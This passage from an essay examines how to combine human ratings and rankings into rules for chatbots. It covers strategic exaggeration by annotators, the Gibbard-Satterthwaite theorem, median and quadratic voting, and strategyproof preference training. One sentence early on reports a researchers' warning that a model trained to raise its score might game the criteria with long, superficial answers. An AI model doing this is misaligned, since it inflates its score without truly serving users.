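The 61 percent figure reflects more than the effect of format. People rated criteria but ranked whole answers, and they may have liked an answer for reasons that none of the criteria covered. The scoring formula and errors in judging which criteria an answer meets could also lower the figure. A closer test would look at individuals, for instance at whether people who rated "take a one-sided stance" strongly negative also ranked one-sided answers low. Participants always ranked the answers before rating the criteria, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their rankings. Randomizing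 the order would show how much this mattered.

The ratings are more useful than rankings for explaining why one model does better than another. One parent asked for help talking to a child about their beliefs on being gay. GPT-5's thinking model met all four core criteria. Its chat model met two, failing to encourage the parent to express unconditional love and to provide both conversation starters and a short script. A developer who disagrees with the criterion about unconditional love can remove it and score the models again. With a ranking, the developer would know only which answer people preferred, and would have to guess why or read the explanations.

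Hitzig and colleagues used CoVal to compare existing models, not to train new ones. They warn that a model trained to raise its score might learn to write long answers that address each criterion superficially. To test how the format affects training, researchers would need to train one model on the rankings and another on the ratings, from the same people and prompts, and then have a new group of people judge both.

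## Exaggerated answers and the rules meant to prevent them

CoVal averages participants' ratings without adjusting them, so a participant who rated a criterion 10 instead of an honest 6 would have given it more weight. Few people would exaggerate in a research study. But if a public exercise decided how a popular chatbot talked about abortion or immigration, some respondents would have good reason to. How much they could gain depends on the response format and the aggregation rule.

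### What the hundred people could gain

In the basic income example, C (the firm verdict) had the highest mean rating when everyone answered honestly, with 665 points in total against 565 for B and 306 for A. The 51 people who like A best can overturn this by rating A 10 and the other two answers 0, which gives A 510 points. The other 49 people can give B or C at most 490, so A wins whatever they do. If the 49 stay honest, A wins even if only 45 of the 51 exaggerate.

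Smaller groups can also change the result. The 29 people who rated B 10 and C 9 prefer B by one point. If 12 of them lower C to 0, C's total falls to 557 and B wins. The 20 who want C can respond by lowering B from 1 to 0, which puts C ahead again by 557 to 545. B then wins if two more of the 29 lower C to 0.

Borda's rule allows a different trick called burying, in which voters rank a strong rival last to hurt it. B wins if everyone ranks honestly, so the 51 might try to bury B.

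| What the 51 do | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rank honestly: A, B, C | 102 | 129 | 69 | B |
| All bury B: A, C, B | 102 | 78 | 120 | C |
| 20 keep B second, 31 put C second | 102 | 98 | 100 | A |

If all 51 bury B, the winner is C, their least favorite. A wins only if between 19 and 23 of them keep B in second place, which takes coordination. Even then, three of the 29 could rank C first and give C the win by 103 to 102. The 49 can always stop A under Borda's rule by agreeing on one rival to rank first, but they cannot stop A when the rule is the mean rating.

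Standard preference training roughly follows Borda's rule, so annotators could exaggerate in comparisons too. The 51 would choose C over B in some of the comparisons between those two answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out this incentive and suggests rules that choose the Condorcet winner as one remedy. In this example, the 49 couldn't change the result under such a rule by exaggerating, because they already vote against A in both of its contests and lose each one 51 to 49.

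### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that no rule for combining rankings can eliminate this problem. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies when respondents may rank the options in any order, the rule picks one winner without using chance, and at least three options can win. Under those conditions, either one person's favorite always wins or somebody can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. The theorem doesn't show how often misreporting would help, or whether people would recognize when it does.

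Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the theorem from a more general result about any procedure in which people each choose an action and their choices together determine the outcome. Only a trivial procedure of this kind can guarantee that everyone has a dominant strategy, an action that is best for them whatever the others do. Filling in a rating scale or an approval ballot is such an action, so Gibbard's result applies to grades even though they can avoid Arrow's theorem.

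With ratings, the difficulty is usually deciding how far apart to place the options, rather than whether to reverse their order. If the race is close between A and C, each of the 29 should rate C as high as possible to keep A out. If it is close between B and C, they should rate C as low as possible to help B win. No rating of C is best in both cases, so they have to guess how other people will rate the options.

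When only two options can win, a majority vote is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. Using chance allows a few more strategyproof rules, which Gibbard (1978) analyzed in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*. One is random dictatorship, in which the organizer picks one respondent at random and adopts that person's favorite. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's answer matters only if they are picked. Among the hundred people, A would win 51 percent of the time, B 29 percent and C 20 percent. The expected mean rating is 4.53, about a third below the best achievable mean of 6.65, which the group would get by always choosing C.

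### Why a strategic rater uses only the ends of the scale

In a large electorate, one person's ratings matter only if they break a tie. For one of the 29, who value B at 10, C at 9 and A at 0, an extra point for C helps in a tie with A and does harm in a tie with B:

value of one more point for C = (chance of an A–C tie) × 9 − (chance of a B–C tie) × 1

This value is the same for every point, so if one point is worth giving, all ten are, and otherwise the person should give none. They should rate C 10 if an A–C tie is more than a ninth as likely as a B–C tie, and 0 if it is less likely than that. An honest 9 is never better than the better of these two ratings.

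Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, proved a general version for rules that add up points. They call a ballot extremal if it is neither an abstention nor a mixture of other available ballots. On a scale from 0 to 10, the extremal ballots give every option either 10 or 0, so they correspond to the ballots in approval voting. Two rules are strategically equivalent in large elections if their extremal ballots differ only in scale. If everyone votes strategically, the intermediate grades on a rating scale therefore make no difference, and the scale works just like approval voting.

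*Overstating*, an earlier version of this work, found that strategic voters need not exaggerate when there are few of them. But offering more grades still makes little difference to which candidates can win.

The theorem assumes that all voters are strategic. A mixture of strategic and honest raters may be worse, because the strategic ones have more influence. An honest member of the 51 rates A two points above C, while one who exaggerates rates A ten points above C and so counts five times as much. This adds to Baujard and colleagues' concern about long scales, because the more grades a scale has, the further an honest rater with mild views can fall short of the full range.

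### How many people exaggerate

The French ballots contradict the prediction that people use only the ends of the scale. Fewer than one in 20 of the 0-to-5 ballots in 2017 contained only 0s and 5s, and Baujard and colleagues treat the use of middle grades as evidence of sincere voting.

But some of those middle grades are weak evidence. A strategic voter can give any grade to a candidate who has no chance of winning, because that grade won't affect the result. Grades for the leading candidates are more informative.

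The experimental ballots also had no effect on the election. The organizers of the 2012 experiment asked people to treat them like real votes, and Baujard and colleagues assumed that participants mixed sincere and strategic thinking as usual, though they acknowledged that they couldn't prove it. In their 2014 article on the same experiment, the researchers reported that some participants had officially voted for someone other than their top-rated candidate, which suggests that French voters sometimes act tactically when their vote counts.

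*Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (2018) cites a study of US primary elections in which about 13 percent of voters behaved in an obviously strategic way, only slightly more than seemed to vote at random. That figure understates people's willingness to vote strategically, because those whose favorite is a front-runner have no need to. Laboratory studies have found that people vote more strategically when they know more about other people's preferences.

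If about 13 percent of the 51 (seven people) exaggerated, C would still win with 637 points to B's 530. Exaggeration at this rate is most likely to change the winner when the honest result is close. If C had led B by 30 points instead of 100, four of the 29 could have changed the winner by lowering their scores for C to 0.

### Median grades

People can shift a mean by exaggerating, because every extra point moves it, but a median moves only if someone's answer crosses it. Suppose a developer asks how firmly a chatbot should state conclusions, from 0 to 10, and adopts the median answer, which is 5. Someone who wants 8 is already above the median, so answering 10 changes nothing, and answering below 5 could only move the result further from 8. If everyone prefers results closer to their own number, no one can do better than by answering honestly, whatever the others do. Hervé Moulin analyzed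 rules of this kind in 1980.

This doesn't contradict the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes people may rank the options in any order. Here, nobody can prefer both 0 and 10 to 5. The answers about basic income also lie along a line, and the median person's favorite is A.

Majority judgment takes the median grade for each option separately, which gives less protection against exaggerated answers. An example with five people grading two proposed rules for a chatbot shows this.

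| Person | Rule X | Rule Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 9 |
| **Median** | **7** | **6** |

X wins if everyone is honest. Person 5 strongly prefers Y but can't change the result, because they already graded X below its median and Y above its median. Person 2 prefers Y by only two points but graded X above its median. By dropping X from 8 to 0, person 2 lowers X's median to 3, and Y wins. So medians remove the advantage of exaggerating for some people but not for everyone.

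They also disregard strong feelings that are honest, such as the 49's low opinion of A.

### Charging the square of the votes

Quadratic voting is meant to record how strongly respondents feel while discouraging them from exaggerating. Respondents use credits to buy votes for or against each proposal, and each additional vote on the same proposal costs more than the last. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 and the third 5, so n votes cost n² credits in total.

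Let v be how much a person cares about a proposal, p the chance that one vote decides the result, and c what a credit is worth to that person for other purposes. The person then wants to maximize

n × p × v − c × n²

Each extra vote adds p × v to the expected benefit, while its cost rises in proportion to the number of votes already bought. The best number of votes is

n = (p × v) / (2c)

If p and c are the same for everyone, the number of votes a person buys is proportional to how much they care, so someone who cares three times as much buys three times as many. If every vote instead cost one credit, anyone who found the first vote worth buying would buy as many as possible.

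With real money, c is lower for rich people, so they would buy more votes, just as they would offer higher payments for a better answer. Surveys avoid this by giving everyone the same number of artificial credits. But with a fixed budget, votes measure only how much a person cares about one proposal relative to the others. With 100 credits and two proposals, someone whose intensities are 3 and 4 casts 6 and 8 votes, using 36 and 64 credits. Someone who cares ten times as much about both proposals casts the same votes.

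Suppose the hundred people vote on each pair of answers, can buy fractions of a vote, and vote in proportion to the difference between their ratings of the two answers. If a credit is worth the same number of rating points to everyone, C beats both other answers. If each person instead has 100 credits to spread over the three pairs, B beats A by 230 votes to 208 and C by 230 to 133. The fixed budget is a form of normalization and, like stretching everyone's ratings to the full scale, it changes the winner from C to B.

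The formula also depends on p. Someone who cares equally about two proposals but thinks the result is twice as likely to be close on one of them should buy twice as many votes on that one. Their votes then partly reflect guesses about how other people will vote.

### Testing quadratic votes against ordinary scales

A survey can't observe how much people care, but it can check whether their answers predict what they do. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, surveyed 3,551 US citizens in October 2018 about ten policies, such as gun control, paid parental leave and a border wall. They randomly assigned each respondent to one of three methods:

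- a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support;
- the same scale, followed by a question about how important the issue was to them personally;
- quadratic voting, with 100 credits to spend across the ten policies.

The respondents then had a chance to act on their opinions. Each was in a lottery for $100 and could promise part of any winnings to an advocacy group for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, the researchers invited some of them to comment on bills about abortion and the minimum wage, and passed the comments on to the Senate.

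On the ordinary scale, many people gave gun control the strongest possible support, including people who donated nothing. Cavaillé and colleagues suspect that some of them were following their party's line. Quadratic voting spread these people out, and those who bought more votes tended to donate more. The difference in donations between people at opposite ends was significantly larger with quadratic voting than with the ordinary scale. For the later tasks, quadratic voting made the relationship between answers and behavior at least twice as strong by this measure. Adding the question about importance strengthened the relationship by at most 50 percent, and none of those improvements was statistically significant.

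Quadratic voting also revealed differences that the ordinary scale hid. On the ordinary scale, almost everyone strongly supported equal pay for men and women. With quadratic voting, the more votes people bought for equal pay, the higher the proportion of women among them, which fits the idea that women care more about it on average.

These results favor quadratic voting less decisively than they first appear to. Few people bought more than seven votes on one issue, so the ends of the quadratic voting scale contain only the most committed respondents. Comparing them with the large groups at the ends of an ordinary scale tends to produce a bigger difference. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that the noise increased along with the signal. In the later tasks, they couldn't establish that quadratic voting was better than the scale with the importance question, which took about the same time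 to answer and didn't need a 90-second instruction video.

More people also dropped out of the quadratic version, 6 percent compared with 1 percent. An earlier test, *Quadratic voting in the wild*, found no such difference. It also concluded that quadratic votes gave a clearer picture of the most strongly motivated respondents than ordinary scales did.

No policy or law depended on the answers in Cavaillé and colleagues' survey. The experiment therefore tested whether a budget reduces careless or partisan overstatement, and its results may not apply to people who are trying to change an outcome. That evidence may still be enough for a developer who wants to know which of ten proposed chatbot rules people care about most.

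### Strategyproof preference training

A respondent can't exaggerate in a single comparison, because they can only choose one answer or the other. But an annotator who makes hundreds of comparisons can choose as if they held more extreme views, and a method that estimates each person's preferences from those choices will reproduce the exaggeration.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and two features of an answer, say brevity and warmth. The first annotator values only brevity and the second only warmth. Training estimates what each annotator values and picks the answer with the highest total estimated value for the two.

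| Answer | Brevity | Warmth | Total if both are honest | Total if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first annotator gets the second answer adopted by repeatedly choosing colder answers, gaining 0.25 while the other annotator loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that two published methods for training on diverse preferences can be manipulated this way. Under one of them, a single strategic annotator can in the worst case destroy almost all of the achievable welfare.

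They also proved that with k annotators, any strategyproof method, meaning one that never rewards misreporting, can in the worst case deliver no more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either let one annotator dictate the outcome or limit it to a fixed pair of options. Suppose 100 people each have a different favorite answer that is worthless to everyone else, and all of them like a compromise answer almost as much as their favorite. A dictator would choose an answer that pleases only one person, even though the compromise would please all 100.

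Their own method gets better results but leaves annotators a small incentive to lie. It estimates each annotator's feature weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and trains the model on a cautious version of the result that allows for estimation error. If three annotators give warmth weights of 0, 1 and 1, the median is 1. If the first pretends to have a weight of −1, the median is still 1, while the mean falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

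The limit on how much an annotator can gain by lying shrinks as each person makes more comparisons, and quadrupling the comparisons halves it. But this guarantee holds only if training can adjust each feature independently. Brevity and thoroughness, for example, would violate that condition, since a model usually can't become both briefer and more thorough.

The method also approaches the best average welfare only if the median weights come close to the average weights as more people take part. That won't happen with opinions like those of the hundred people, where a slim majority cares a little and a large minority cares a great deal. If the number of annotators doubles, each must also make about four times as many comparisons to keep one part of the bound on lost welfare from growing. Public exercises usually ask many people for only a few answers each.

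*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of exaggerated answers by discarding strength of preference. It treats a deployed model as facing a series of choices between two actions. For each choice, the method uses a person's reported weights only to work out which action that person would pick, and then takes a vote. Someone who multiplies all their weights by ten still casts the same votes.

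This voting method is strategyproof because each vote has only two possible results, and because Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that a model's value to a person is the sum of its values to them on each choice. Nobody can gain by voting against their preference on one question to influence another. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe every strategyproof method as offering each person a menu of possible model behaviors and adopting the one that person likes best. A person's answers can't change what is on their menu, so exaggerating them doesn't help.

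Voting question by question has the usual weakness of majority rule, which would choose A over C among the hundred people. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider random dictatorship and show that a single trained model can reproduce its average effect. A minority would influence such a model in proportion to its size.

### Paid annotators, volunteers and campaigns

A developer has to weigh these losses against the chance that respondents will try to manipulate the result. Most paid annotators probably care less about a chatbot's political opinions than about finishing quickly and keeping their job. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) lists payment alongside influence as a motive for misreporting. If annotators know that the developer discards unusual answers, as Nvidia's cleaning rules did, or pays for agreement with the majority, they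 have a reason to report what they think others will say. This would hide disagreement, whereas exaggeration makes it look larger.

Several researchers have designed payment schemes that make honest answers the most profitable. Kleine Buening and colleagues think they are often impractical. Most of these schemes also assume that annotators answer once, but someone who works for a developer over many rounds can build a reputation and use it later.

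Ordinary users who rate a chatbot's answers have yet another set of motives. *Users as Annotators* (2025) observes that most research on annotators' incentives assumes contracted professionals. It proposes using differences in performance between models to estimate how reliable each user's choices are. This can catch people who click at random, but it would probably miss someone who judges factual answers carefully and exaggerates only on questions about abortion, where no answer is known to be better.

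People who accept a survey invitation may care about the subject, but each is one of about a thousand and doesn't know how the others will answer. Under the mean rating, they can still exaggerate without coordinating, by giving their favorite the top grade and its rivals the bottom one. Burying an option under Borda's rule is riskier, because the 51 in the example got their worst result when they all did it.

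An organized campaign can solve the coordination problem by assigning each member a ballot. It can also exploit quadratic voting. Suppose two people have 100 credits each and care about different rules. Acting alone, each buys 10 votes for their own rule. If they agree that each will spend 50 credits on each rule, both rules get about 14 votes. With Polis's consensus score, a campaign whose members vote alike might form its own opinion group, which could then block a statement by disagreeing with it.

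How a developer recruits people is therefore at least as important as the aggregation rule. If 1 percent of the population belongs to a campaign, a random sample of 1,000 people will include about ten of its members. In an open online poll, the same campaign could supply most of the votes. A developer can also choose at random which answers or statements each person sees and limit how many judgments anyone can make. People vote more strategically when they know what others want, so the developer can keep running totals private until the poll closes.
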